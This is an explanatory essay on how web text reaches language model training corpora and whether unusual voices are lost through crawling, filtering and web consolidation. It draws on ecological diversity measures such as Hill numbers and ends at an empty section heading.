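# Measuring the Loss of Unusual Voices in Web-Scale Training Data

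## How does web text reach a language model, and where can a voice be lost?

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting existing text, piece by piece. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) note in *Organize the Web* that today's leading models rely overwhelmingly on text from the web, which automated programs collect by the billion pages. Any moral outlooks a model picks up in this first round of learning come from that text. Several changes might be making the text less varied. Writing may be moving from separate websites to a few large ones, old sites go offline, and developers have become choosier about the pages they keep. If unusual voices are dropping out, models might end up expressing a narrower range of values. Judging whether that is happening requires some knowledge of how writing gets from its author to a model.

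An invented example will help. A retired ferry pilot keeps a website of forty essays. Some record tides and old timetables. The others argue for a conviction he shares with almost nobody, which is that people should refuse to make any decision whose effects will outlive them, so that endowments, perpetual trusts and most dams are wrong. His writing can go missing from a model's training text in five ways:

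- he never publishes it openly;
- it disappears before anyone copies it;
- it stays online, but no crawler fetches it;
- a filter removes it;
- it stays in, but shrinks as a share of the whole.

### From the author to a snapshot

Each essay is a page, meaning one document at one web address (URL). All forty are on one domain, a registered web name such as example.org. If he had used Blogger, Google's free blogging service, his address would have ended in blogspot.com. Blogspot.com is a platform, meaning a domain where many people publish under rules that one company or organisation sets. In a count of domains, his site and blogspot.com each count as one, even though blogspot.com holds the work of millions of people.

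He might also have skipped the web and written to friends in a chat group. The Wayback Machine leaves out password-protected pages, and chat and email that nobody has posted publicly, according to the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine General Information*. Other crawls of the public web have much the same limit. This makes the first kind of loss very hard to measure, because a crawl that lacks his essays looks the same whether he wrote them privately or never wrote them.

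Suppose he does publish, and a local history society links to him. The link matters because a crawler, the program that fetches pages, finds most new addresses by following links from pages it already knows. For open training data, the crawler is usually that of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Its data is free, and the collection now exceeds 10 petabytes. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) reports more than 90 archives since 2013, each covering 2 to 3 billion URLs. Each archive, or snapshot, is the set of pages captured in one crawl, and a new one appears roughly every month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, an average of about 65 pages per domain. About 0.7 billion of the URLs were new to the collection.

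Common Crawl does not hold a copy of the whole web, according to its director and its main crawl engineer, whom Baack (2024) interviewed for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. The crawler takes only some pages from each domain, and more from domains that are better linked. A given snapshot might therefore hold a dozen of the pilot's essays, or none.

Absence from one snapshot proves little, however. Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, explains that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026). An essay that the pilot last edited in 2014 may be missing from this month's snapshot because the crawler fetched it years ago and now rarely revisits it.

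Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano model the web as an urn from which a crawler draws repeatedly. In each round, a page drops out and a new page replaces it, or it survives and the crawler fetches it, or it survives and the crawler misses it. If α is the chance of surviving and c is the crawl coverage (the share of eligible pages that one crawl fetches), the three chances are 1 − α, αc and α(1 − c). For half-yearly crawls of German academic sites, Paris and colleagues estimated α at about 0.62 and c at about 0.51, leaving aside a small core of permanent pages. In a typical round, then, about 38% of the pages drop out, and the crawler fetches 32% and misses the remaining 30%, which are still online. This survival rate is based on what the crawler sees, which can differ from how long a page actually stays online. The model distinguishes pages that vanished before capture from pages that are online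 but uncrawled, which look identical in a single snapshot. A later crawl can still pick up the uncrawled pages.

The other major collection is the Wayback Machine, which the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, has been filling since 1996. Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025) reports that it passed that number in October 2025. It preserves pages so that a visitor can enter an address, pick a date and see the page more or less as it stood. Common Crawl is meant for bulk analysis by machine. It stores few images, and its files are awkward for reading a single page. The Wayback Machine is poorly suited to bulk use, and the Internet Archive has had to add protections against waves of automated traffic. A study of lost voices can use the Wayback Machine mainly as evidence of what once existed and Common Crawl as evidence of what a developer could readily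 have used.

The line between them is blurred. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a training dataset of 41 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from 71 collections in Arquivo.pt, an archive of the Portuguese web. Text that has disappeared from the live web can reach a model through such an archive, or through old Common Crawl snapshots, whose files do not change once written. If the pilot stops paying for his domain, his essays can still reach a model, provided somebody copied them first.

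### From a snapshot to a model

Raw snapshots are too full of menus, spam and repetition to train on. Developers extract the readable text, filter it, remove duplicates and mix in other sources to produce the corpus. Most of the largest companies don't disclose this process, and Baack notes that several of them run their own crawlers, so open projects have to serve as proxies. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *CuraWeb*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), documents a corpus they built at the Chinese company Meituan. The two teams order the steps for cutting down Common Crawl differently.

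| Web documents left (billions) | *Olmo 3* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 252.6 | 184.9 |
| After step 1 | 38.8 (rules on spam, length, language and so on) | 41.4 (exact copies removed) |
| After step 2 | 9.7 (copies and near-copies removed) | 39.1 (blocklist of spam and adult sites) |
| After step 3 | 3.15 (selection for the training mix) | 34.2 (rules on the form of the text) |
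| After step 4 | – | 23.2 (quality scores from a model) |
| After step 5 | – | 6.4 (near-copies removed) |

About one document in eighty survives in the Olmo column. That ratio doesn't measure the share of voices that survive, because the starting figure counts a page again each time a snapshot captured it, and the Olmo developers pooled 104 snapshots. Li and colleagues removed exact copies first, which eliminated 78% of their documents. If twenty snapshots hold the same essay by the pilot, removing duplicates deletes nineteen copies but none of the content. It may even increase his share of the remaining data, since text that other sites had repeated thousands of times is reduced far more than his.

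Filtering removes the text itself, and how much it removes depends heavily on the settings. Li and colleagues kept 34.2 billion documents after loosening the usual rules, and calculate that the original rules would have kept 12.7 billion. Whether the other 21.5 billion were kept depended on where engineers set a few thresholds. Both teams also excluded every language but English, so they would discard the pilot's essays if he wrote in Frisian.

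A voice can also be lost when its text stays in the corpus but its share falls, and this loss is the easiest to overlook. The Olmo corpus contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76.1% of them, academic PDFs 13.6%, and code, mathematics and encyclopedias most of the remainder. If all forty essays got into the corpus at a thousand tokens each, they would account for about one token in 150 million. The developers also sort web text into 24 topics, rank the pages within each topic by a quality score, and repeat the highest-scoring ones. In one example they drop the bottom 40% and use the top 5% seven times. If a topic averages two copies per page, a page that appears once has half its previous share of that topic. The mix also leans strongly towards science and software, which leaves less room for essays on how to live. A list of the sites in the corpus would include the pilot's domain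 but would not show its share of the text.

The corpus is then used for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has not been trained to answer questions. (The Olmo developers train on a further 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, before they call the result a base model.) In post-training, the developers train the model on sample answers and reward it for better ones, which shapes how it responds to people. A chatbot that never expresses the pilot's view may have been trained on it in pretraining and later learned to answer in other ways, so the view's absence from its answers is weak evidence that the corpus lacked it.

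### What makes a voice unusual

The pilot is an easy case because his essays are both rare and different from the rest. From here on, an unusual voice means an author or viewpoint that supplies a small share of the text and differs from what is common in it.

Ecologists have good reason to distinguish a species' rarity from its distinctiveness. *Rare Species Support Vulnerable Functions in High-Diversity Ecosystems* defined a species as locally rare if it had less than 5% of the abundance of the most abundant species. It measured distinctiveness separately, as the distance between a species and the rest of the species pool across several traits. Among the fish, trees and plants studied, rarer species tended to be more distinctive, but there were many exceptions. *Functional rarity of plants in German hay meadows* points out that it remains hard to identify which rare species have an outsized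 effect on their ecosystem.

Rarity and unusualness are also separate properties in web pages. A family's holiday diary is rare in the sense that its author contributes very little text, but it resembles countless other holiday diaries, so a model would lose little of moral interest without it. The same is largely true of the pilot's timetables. A large religious movement that publishes tens of thousands of pages of doctrine may teach things further from ordinary opinion than anything the pilot believes, but its text is so plentiful that a careless filter could remove half of it without silencing the movement.

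Rare species tend to be distinctive, but rare web text may not be. A lot of what is rare online is junk, and a measure of difference alone would rank a garbled page above the pilot's essays. Rarity also depends on what is being counted. The pilot is rare as an author, but his viewpoint isn't rare if ten thousand people argue the same thing on forums.

### A chain of three claims

The hypothesis about lost voices runs as follows:

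1. The web consolidates: a growing share of public writing sits on fewer domains.
2. The corpus narrows: unusual voices make up less of the text on which developers train models.
3. The model's range of values narrows: it expresses fewer outlooks, or gives the rare ones less weight than it otherwise would.

No known study tests all three claims on the same set of voices. Domain counts provide evidence about the first, and records of crawling and filtering, like those above, provide evidence about the second. Testing the third requires experiments on models.

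The first claim could be true and the second false. If the pilot closes his site and reposts the essays on Blogger, the web has one fewer domain, but crawlers can still collect his words. A corpus that pools a decade of old snapshots also changes more slowly than the live web. But if he moves to Facebook, which blocks Common Crawl, that crawler can't collect his new writing. The effect of consolidation on a corpus therefore depends a good deal on which platforms writers move to.

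Filtering can also narrow a corpus even when the web itself doesn't change. Li and colleagues sorted 50 million documents from each of several collections into 26 broad topics and measured how evenly the documents were spread across them. The raw crawl scored 4.442 bits of entropy, equivalent to about 22 equally common topics. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of pages that a classifier rated as educational, scored 3.733 bits, or about 13 topics. But across 105 finer categories, four of the five filtered corpora were more evenly spread than the raw crawl. Topics are also only a rough stand-in for values, since a corpus could keep every topic and lose most of the disagreement within each.

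The step from the second claim to the third is the least certain. A model might still learn the pilot's outlook from a novelist or a hostile reviewer after his own essays have gone. Or text that makes up one token in 150 million may never have had a detectable effect, so removing it would change nothing. The third claim could also be true while the second is false, if post-training narrows the answers of a model trained on a corpus as varied as any before it.

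## Has the web consolidated into fewer sites?

The web has not literally consolidated into fewer sites, judging by the number of registered domain names. *Evolution of diversity and dominance of companies in online activity* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2021) cites figures of about 79 million names in 2006 and 329 million in 2016. *The Web unpacked* (Xavier, 2024) uses a count of 354 million for June 2023. Growth has slowed a great deal, and many registered names have no website.

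The more serious claim is that a few domains are taking a growing share of what people link to and visit. McCarthy and colleagues measured this over more than a decade.

### Links as a measure of attention

They treated a link in a post as a sign that somebody thought the linked site deserved attention. They used a public archive of Reddit comments from December 2005 to December 2019 and a 1% sample of tweets from September 2011 to September 2019. They reduced each link to its domain, so a link to any YouTube video counted towards youtube.com, and tallied the links by month. They considered a domain active in a month if at least one post linked to it.

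To describe how unevenly the links fell, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists apply to market concentration and ecologists know as the Simpson index. It is the sum of the squared shares. If three sites receive 50%, 30% and 20% of all links, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. In other words, two links picked at random have a 38% chance of leading to the same site. Three equal sites would give 0.33, and one site with every link would give 1. (The reciprocal, here about 2.6, is one of the Hill numbers that ecologists use.)

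Because the HHI squares each site's share, small sites barely affect it. Suppose two sites keep their 50% and 30%, and a thousand tiny sites share the other 20% equally. The HHI is then 0.34004. If 500 of the tiny sites close and the rest pick up their links, it rises only to 0.34008. A rising HHI is therefore good evidence that the biggest sites are gaining, but it tells us almost nothing about sites like the ferry pilot's.

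The researchers also proposed a measure called link originality, the number of different domains divided by the number of links. A hundred links to three sites score 0.03, and a hundred links to a hundred sites score 1. They reasoned that the typical domain gets only one link a month, so a rise in the average number of links per domain must come from the popular domains. In *How technology is influencing economic diversity*, a World Economic Forum summary for a general audience, they reported that 100 random links on Reddit led to about five different domains, down from more than 20 a decade earlier. Some of that fall may come from Reddit's growth, because the ratio tends to drop as a sample gets larger. The whole Reddit dataset, pooled, has only about 1.2 domains per 100 links.

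The top-ten shares are easier to interpret.

| | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 6.1 billion | 11.8 billion |
| Links in them | 354 million | 1.55 billion |
| Different domains | 4.4 million | 10.2 million |
| Active domains per month, start to end | about 1,000 to over 10,000 | 246,000 to 447,000 |
| Top ten domains' share of links | about 35% (2006) to 60% (2019) | about 50% (2011) to 70% (2019) |

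On both platforms, the number of active domains multiplied, but the top ten took a larger share of links and the HHI rose. On Reddit, the share of links going to all other domains fell from about 65% to about 40%. Those domains probably still received far more links than before, because Reddit's total number of links grew by much more than the factor of 1.6 needed to offset their smaller share.

The rise on Twitter was uneven. Concentration eased around 2014 before climbing again.

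I would expect some of the change to reflect who was posting.

A small early community and a mass audience are likely to link to different things, even if the web itself stays the same. Twitter also has many automated posts, and the researchers acknowledge that bots can post large numbers of links to services that few people visit.

Their third source is Common Crawl's map of links between domains, which doesn't depend on the users of a social network. Common Crawl scores each domain by PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine. A domain scores highly if many domains link to it, and more so if those domains score highly themselves. The scores add up to one, so the combined score of the top thousand domains can be read as a market share. Between 2017 and 2020, the shares of the top 1,000, the top 10,000 and the top million all rose. By 2020, the top million held almost half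 of the total, and the top thousand held roughly half of that. This is better evidence about the web as a whole, although it covers only three years and Common Crawl's crawler favours well-linked domains.

McCarthy and colleagues also followed domains by year of birth. A domain is born when somebody first links to it on Reddit, and it counts as alive in any month when somebody links to it again. Just under 40% of the domains born in 2006 were alive five years later. For recent cohorts the figure is below 5%. (The researchers attach that figure to the 2019 cohort, which can't have reached the age of five in data that end in 2019. Their World Economic Forum summary gives a little over 3% for domains born in 2015.)

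They conclude that the web has become more hostile to newcomers, but Reddit's growth could also explain the fall in survival. In 2006 a small group of people linked to about a thousand domains a month, probably the better-known ones. As Reddit grew, its users must have posted many more links to obscure sites that nobody mentioned again. Survival would then fall even if conditions had not become harder for any site. This definition counts a site that people mention once a year as dead in most months, though its pages may still be online.

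### Why the leaders might keep gaining

Part of the proposed explanation is preferential attachment, the tendency of new links to go to sites that already have many. People link to sites they have come across, and they come across well-linked sites more often.

Preferential attachment preserves a site's early lead in share of links but, in its simplest form, doesn't enlarge it. Suppose site A has 60 links and site B has 40, and the next link goes to each with a probability equal to its current share. A's expected total is then 60.6 links out of 101, which is still 60%. If some links go to new sites, A's expected share falls. Preferential attachment can therefore explain why the web is so unequal, but a rise in the top ten's share from 35% to 60% must have some further cause.

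Studies of other networks don't settle the matter. Kunegis (2020), in *Modeling the Evolution of Networks as Shrinking Structural Diversity*, tracked 27 growing networks, including Facebook friendships, emails at Enron and film ratings, though not the web's own links. In 24 of them, inequality rose as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when every member has the same number of links, to nearly 1, when one member has them all. But in 23 of the 27, inequality fell as measured by Jain's index.

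Kunegis treats Jain's index as the exception, but it is closely related to the HHI. It equals 1 divided by the product of the HHI and the number of members, so if it rises while a network gains members, the HHI must have fallen. A network can become more unequal even as its HHI falls, because many newcomers with one or two links each increase inequality while reducing the leaders' share of the total. Whether growing networks become less diverse therefore depends on the measure, and by the one McCarthy and colleagues chose, most of these networks became more diverse.

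Another force may be the network effect, in which a service becomes more useful as more people use it. A video site with more viewers attracts more people who make videos, and their videos attract more viewers. McCarthy and colleagues propose that each online function, such as search or ride sharing, goes through three phases. In infancy, a burst of different businesses appears. In development, the number of competitors peaks and begins to fall. In maturity, most users converge on one dominant organisation. Their example of a late arrival is Cuil, a search engine that raised over $30 million, reached 0.2% of the world's search users in July 2008 and closed in 2010.

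The evidence for the phases is weaker than the evidence for concentration. The researchers selected twelve functions, picked a leading company in each, and added its three main rivals as of January 2017. Their chart shows links to these functions appearing and then growing. It leaves out most of the companies that competed in each function, so it can't show whether the number of competitors fell.

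The theory also fits search engines better than essays. Most people need only one search engine, but a reader who likes one essay on perpetual trusts may well want another by somebody else. In writing, the network effect mostly benefits the hosting platform, because writers attract readers to it and those readers attract more writers. That would produce a few dominant platforms, but not a few dominant authors.

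### Attention and text

Models train on text, and the number of links to a site is a poor measure of how much text it holds. A million links to one YouTube video don't add any essays to a corpus, and the pilot's forty essays contain the same amount of text however many sites link to them.

Attention can still affect a corpus indirectly, because a crawler is more likely to miss a site that has lost its links, and the site's author may stop writing if no readers come. But Common Crawl only samples each domain, so the text in a snapshot is probably spread more evenly than readers' attention. Link counts alone can't show which effect is larger.

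Counting pages comes closer to measuring text. Holzmann, Nejdl and Anand (2016), in *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains*, used the Internet Archive's records to trace 1,444 popular German domains from 1996 to 2013. The number of pages on them grew exponentially, at a rate that would almost double it in two years. This is weak evidence of consolidation, because the sample includes only domains that were popular in 2014 and so omits sites that flourished in 2000 and then failed. The growth also roughly followed the growth in registered domains, so the popular sites may only have kept pace with the web.

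McCarthy and colleagues studied competition between companies, and they use "domain" and "company" interchangeably. That is reasonable for comparing Uber with Lyft, but a study of voices that did the same would count everyone who has ever posted a video on YouTube as one company, and the ferry pilot as a business that failed to find customers. Publicity for the paper overlooked this difference. Open Forum's *The endangered species of the internet* described the number of "distinctive sources and voices" as "proven to be in long-term decline". The researchers did not count voices, and the number of active domains in their data rose.

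### What has happened since 2020?

The Reddit and Twitter data end in 2019, and the Common Crawl data end in May 2020. The more recent studies considered here measure visits instead of links, and the two can differ a good deal, so the newer results can't be added to the same trend lines.

Xavier estimated from the analytics company Similarweb's data for August to October 2023 that about 3,000 domains received half of all visits to the web. Similarweb's lists leave out the least visited sites, so Xavier had to extrapolate, and other reasonable assumptions give figures from about 1,300 to 63,000. Even 63,000 is less than 0.02% of registered domains. Ownership is even more concentrated. Sites owned by Alphabet, including Google and YouTube, received almost half of the visits to the 116 most popular domains. Three months of data can't show a trend, but attention was very concentrated in 2023.

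Chatbots have since given people another way to find information. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) followed the desktop browsing of 2,041 American households that adopted chatbots in late 2022 and 2023, and compared households already using them with those that hadn't started yet. After adoption, households' searches eventually fell by more than 20%. Small sites lost visits, but the most visited sites did not.

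UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* gives the figures by site size. Seven sites accounted for the top quarter of all traffic, and about 4.5 million shared the bottom quarter. The 500 largest sites had no significant decline, but traffic to the sites in the bottom quarter fell by 41.8%. This finding supports the consolidation hypothesis more directly than any other since 2020, but it describes early adopters and chatbots that mostly couldn't search the web or link to it.

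In seeming contrast, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Search* that people visited more websites each week after they took up chatbots, and that the increase lasted. They studied 4,394 people who started using chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. The two results may be compatible, because somebody can visit more sites in a week and still make fewer visits to small ones. Gholami and colleagues also followed people for 12 weeks after adoption, while the fall in searching that Padilla and colleagues found took about 20 weeks to appear. People may also take up a chatbot just when they have a complicated task, which would send them to more sites anyway.

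Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, examined American desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, when OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. They calculated a normalised HHI, which subtracts the minimum possible value for the number of sites, of 0.0191 for visits from Google to other sites and 0.0055 for visits from ChatGPT. Two random visits from Google therefore had about a 1.9% chance of going to the same domain, compared with about 0.6% for ChatGPT. Reddit, Amazon and TikTok took larger shares of Google's visits, while academic and reference sites took larger shares of ChatGPT's.

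Visits from ChatGPT were spread more widely across sites than visits from Google, but there were too few to help small sites much. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. In the whole dataset, Google sent out 31.5 million visits and ChatGPT 168,000. The wider spread also appears only when all households are pooled. Among households that followed many links from both services, each household's visits from ChatGPT were more concentrated than its visits from Google, so the variety seems to come from different people going to different sites.

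Google now sends fewer people to other websites. In the first four months of 2026, as many as 68% of American Google searches ended without a click to another public website, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro that UCLA Anderson Review cites. Large sites are losing readers too. Human page views on Wikipedia, for example, fell by about 8% in 2025.

It is unclear from these studies whether the leading sites' share kept rising after 2020. There is better evidence that search engines and chatbots now answer questions that once sent readers to a website. That could discourage people from publishing even if the remaining readers are spread more evenly across sites.

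### Many writers at one address

Even if the leading sites did keep gaining share, the variety of writing on the web might still have increased, because platforms let people publish who would never have built a site. They can post a comment without the money or patience needed to register a domain.

In McCarthy and colleagues' data, all 6.1 billion Reddit comments sit on one domain. They put Twitter's worldwide users at 328 million, about as many as there were registered domain names in 2016. Many of those users only read, but even a small fraction of them would be a very large number of authors. In Xavier's sample of 116 leading domains, sites with user-supplied content received 77% of visits, excluding search engines. If a million new writers join Reddit and other people link to what they write, the HHI goes up, so their arrival looks like a loss of diversity.

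The usual reply is that people on the same platform end up writing alike. Xavier argues that platforms set the rules for viewing, posting and interacting, and determine what happens to the results. This could narrow what people write in several ways. Until 2017 Twitter limited most posts to 140 characters, which is enough to say that endowments are wrong but not to explain why. Moderators delete some posts, and a crawler that arrives later can't collect them. Downvoted comments usually stay on the page, where a crawler may still find them, so ranking narrows the text mainly if writers learn what gets rewarded and start producing it.

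These effects are plausible, but Xavier's data cover only where visits go. Neither the link counts nor the traffic studies compare what people write on platforms with what they write on their own sites. Reddit also has many communities, with different moderators and different ideas of what is reasonable, so a view that gets deleted in one may be conventional in another. People who argue that platforms make writing more uniform tend to overlook this and treat a platform as one community. Somebody with the pilot's convictions might find a dozen sympathisers on Reddit and keep writing because of them.

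A fair test would compare platform posts and independent pages on the same topic, from the same years and in equal amounts, and measure how widely opinions vary in each group. Following the same writers as they moved from their own sites to a platform would be better still, because people who build websites may be unusual to begin with, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute their unusual opinions to the website.

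Platforms have kept their readers better than small sites. Padilla and colleagues found that chatbot adoption did not significantly affect visits to Reddit, Wikipedia or social media, though visits to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell sharply. An unusual opinion posted on Reddit may be more likely to keep finding readers than one on a site that depends on search engines for visitors.

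Writing on a platform is less safe in another respect, because one company decides for all its writers whether to pay the bills, admit crawlers or shut down. Forty people with their own domains would each decide separately. A platform can also put writing behind a login, where a public crawler can't read it. By Xavier's count, at least 24% of visits to the leading domains go to sites that require a login.

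## How do ecologists measure diversity, and what would their measures show here?

Reddit users linked to more and more domains between 2005 and 2019, but a growing share of the links went to the top ten. Diversity therefore rose if it is measured by the number of domains, but fell if it is measured by how concentrated the links were.

Ecologists have had the same trouble measuring the diversity of beetles and fish. They had so many conflicting indices that Hurlbert, in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971), concluded that the term "species diversity" now conveyed only "something to do with community structure". Two years later, the ecologist Mark Hill published a formula that covers most of the popular indices. The indices give different results mainly because they weight rare and common species differently.

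Hill's formula works for anything that can be sorted into kinds. In the examples below, the kinds are mostly sites, and a site's share is the fraction of the text that comes from it. Sites may not be the best thing to count, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

### One formula for three measures

In one invented corpus, A, ten sites each supply 10% of the text. In another, B, one platform supplies 64% and 36 small sites supply 1% each. B has more sites, but two tokens picked at random from B have a 41% chance of coming from the same site, compared with 10% in A.

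Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), converts all such indices into one unit, the number of equally large sites that would give the same value. In a corpus of D equal sites, each has a share of 1/D, so the HHI is D × (1/D)², or 1/D. The HHI of B is 0.64² + 36 × 0.01² = 0.4132. Solving 1/D = 0.4132 gives D ≈ 2.4, so by this index B is about as diverse as a corpus of 2.4 equal sites.

The same steps work with any other power q in place of the square. Add up every site's share raised to the power q, and write the total as Σ p_i^q. For D equal sites the total is D × (1/D)^q, which simplifies to D^(1−q). Setting the two equal and solving for D gives the Hill number of order q:

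D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0, every share raised to the power zero is 1, so D_0 is the number of sites, or richness. At q = 2, the formula becomes 1 divided by the HHI.

At q = 1 the exponent is 1/0, which is undefined, but D_q approaches a limit as q gets close to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln D_q = ln(Σ p_i^q) / (1 − q). The top and bottom both approach zero as q approaches 1, and the ratio of their slopes (L'Hôpital's rule) is −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is Shannon entropy, H. So D_1 = e^H. Entropy measures uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2, it is roughly the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify which site a random token came from. For B, H is 1.94 in natural logarithms, so D_1 is about 7.0.

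Hill used a different method, which *The community ecology perspective of omics data* describes as taking the inverse of an average share. A token picked at random from B comes from a site with a share of 0.64 on 64% of draws, and from a site with a share of 0.01 on the other 36%. The ordinary average of these shares is 0.413, and its reciprocal is 2.4. The geometric mean is 0.143, with a reciprocal of 7.0, and the harmonic mean is 0.027, with a reciprocal of 37. All three reciprocals are correct answers to how many sites B effectively has, and choosing q means choosing which average to use.

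### Which order suits a concern for rare voices?

Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, recommend plotting D_q against q as a curve, which they call a diversity profile. The table gives points on the profiles of A and B. The last column shows B after 18 of its 36 small sites close and the other 18 take over their text, leaving each with 2% of the total.

| Order q | Corpus A | Corpus B | Corpus B after half its small sites close |
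|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (richness) | 10 | 37 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 19.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 (1/HHI) | 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Infinity (1/largest share) | 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Corpus A's profile is flat because its sites are all the same size. Corpus B's profile starts well above A's and drops below it at a q of about 0.83. Which corpus is more diverse therefore depends on how much weight we choose to give rare sites.

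Crossings like this are common in nature. Leinster and Cobbold cite a survey of seabed animals at 16 sites off Norway, where the profiles crossed for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. On a Caribbean coral reef, surveyors found three fewer species in 2005 than in 1996. But the two years' profiles crossed at a q of only about 0.3, and at every q from 1 upwards diversity was higher in 2005 by the equivalent of two or three species, because the reef had lost some rare corals but become more even.

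For Reddit's links, by contrast, D_0 rose and D_2 fell, so the profiles for the two dates must cross somewhere between orders 0 and 2. The number of domains and the HHI aren't enough to locate the crossing.

The last column of the table shows why the order matters for somebody like the ferry pilot. When half the small sites close, richness falls by 49%, D_0.5 by 42% and D_1 by 22%. D_2 falls by less than 1%, because small sites contribute almost nothing to the HHI.

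Richness has the opposite weakness. Suppose that no small site closes, but each shrinks from 1% of the text to 0.1%, and the platform grows to 96.4%. Richness stays at 37, but D_0.5 drops from 19.4 to 4.5. For a study of rare voices, I would therefore want at least richness and D_0.5, and preferably the whole profile. The choice of 0.5 is arbitrary, but an order between 0 and 1 responds both when small sites disappear and when a platform's growth reduces their share.

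In *From metrics to meaning*, Newman and Peres-Neto argue that choosing q is not a scientific decision at all. They imagine a biologist who must recommend which of two places to open to developers. One has more species, and the other has fewer species in more even numbers. No measurement can settle which is more diverse, because the answer depends on what the biologist values. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) likewise leave it to the researcher to choose how sensitive the measure should be to rare species. The choice of goal does seem to depend on values, but once someone has said they care about rare voices, only some orders suit that concern.

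The low orders that best suit the pilot are also the hardest to estimate, because they give the most weight to the rarest sites, which a sample is most likely to miss.

### Why raw entropy misleads

Suppose a developer pools two corpora of equal size that have no sites in common, each with a diversity of d. The pooled corpus ought to have a diversity of 2d. Leinster and Cobbold call this property replication. In its general form, m groups of equal size and equal diversity d, with nothing in common, must have a combined diversity of md.

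Hill numbers satisfy this principle at every order. Pooling the two corpora halves every share and doubles the number of sites. If the two have the same set of shares, pooling multiplies the total Σ p_i^q by 2 × (1/2)^q, or 2^(1−q). The Hill number is that total raised to the power 1/(1−q), so it exactly doubles. If B were in English and a Portuguese corpus had the same set of shares, pooling them would raise richness from 37 to 74, D_1 from 7.0 to 14.0 and D_2 from 2.4 to 4.8.

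Pooling adds ln 2, about 0.69, to entropy in natural logarithms, whatever the starting value, rather than doubling it. For the two copies of B, entropy rises from 1.94 to 2.64, an increase of 36%. For two corpora of a million equal sites each, it rises from 13.8 to 14.5, an increase of only 5%, so the same doubling looks smaller when the corpora are more diverse.

A large loss can therefore look trivial. Newman and Peres-Neto repeat an example of Jost's in which a continent loses half of its 30 million equally common species. Entropy falls from 17.2 to 16.5, which most readers would take for a minor change. D_1 falls from 30 million to 15 million. (They add that D_2 would stay at 1, but this is a slip. With equally common species, every Hill number equals the number of species, so D_2 halves as well.)

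Studies of training data often report entropy, which can make a difference in diversity look smaller than effective numbers do. The entropies that Li and colleagues calculated for broad topics in the raw crawl and in FineWeb-Edu differ by only 16%, but the effective numbers of topics differ by 39%.

### Diversity within sites and between them

Ecologists also separate the variety within each place from the differences between places. Alpha diversity is the average diversity within a place, and gamma diversity is the diversity of all the places pooled. Beta diversity is gamma divided by alpha, which gives the effective number of completely different places. For places of equal size, beta ranges from 1, when they are all identical, to the number of places, when they have no species in common.

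To see why this is useful, suppose the kinds are viewpoints, and three forums of equal size discuss what people owe to later generations. At first, each forum has two equally common views that nobody on the other forums expresses. A decade later, all three forums have the same four views, each equally common.

| | Alpha (within a forum) | Beta (between forums) | Gamma (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
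| At first | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| A decade later | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The forums have become identical, and two of the six original views have disappeared. But the range of opinion within each forum has doubled, so a study that measured variety only within sites would report a gain.

Gamma bears most directly on the second claim in the chain, that the corpus narrows, because a developer pools the forums before training. A fall in beta is not enough to establish that claim, so people who complain that every site now looks the same may be right even if the corpus has not narrowed. If every forum had adopted all six views, alpha would be 6, beta 1 and gamma still 6. The forums would be just as alike as in the table, but the pooled text would have lost nothing. The views would also be safer, since none would disappear if a single forum closed.

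The same division helps with the argument that platforms make people write alike. A researcher could treat each Reddit community as a place and calculate how much of Reddit's variety lies within communities and how much between them.

To calculate alpha at order 1, Jost averages the places' entropies, weighted by size, and then converts the average to an effective number. Averaging the effective numbers instead can produce an alpha larger than gamma, which makes no sense. At other orders, alpha has several competing definitions when the places differ in size, and Jost advises against using 1 − HHI to calculate it then. Websites differ enormously in size, which is a good reason to use order 1 here, even if a lower order suits rare voices better.

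Dividing raw indices is also a mistake. Jost imagines two equally weighted bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and none shared. A popular measure of similarity divides the average index within communities by the index for both communities combined. With 1 − HHI, the result is 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99, which would normally mean the communities are nearly identical. With effective numbers, it is 50 / 100, or 0.5, the lowest possible value for two communities and the correct result for communities with no species in common.

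Some ecologists define beta as gamma minus alpha instead. In the first row of the table, this would give 4, the number of views a reader of one forum would miss. Newman and Peres-Neto think subtraction suits questions about how much each place adds to a region, while division is better for comparing regions. For comparing the web in two years, division seems more useful, because the result does not depend on how diverse the average site was.

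### Earlier uses on Twitter and chatbots

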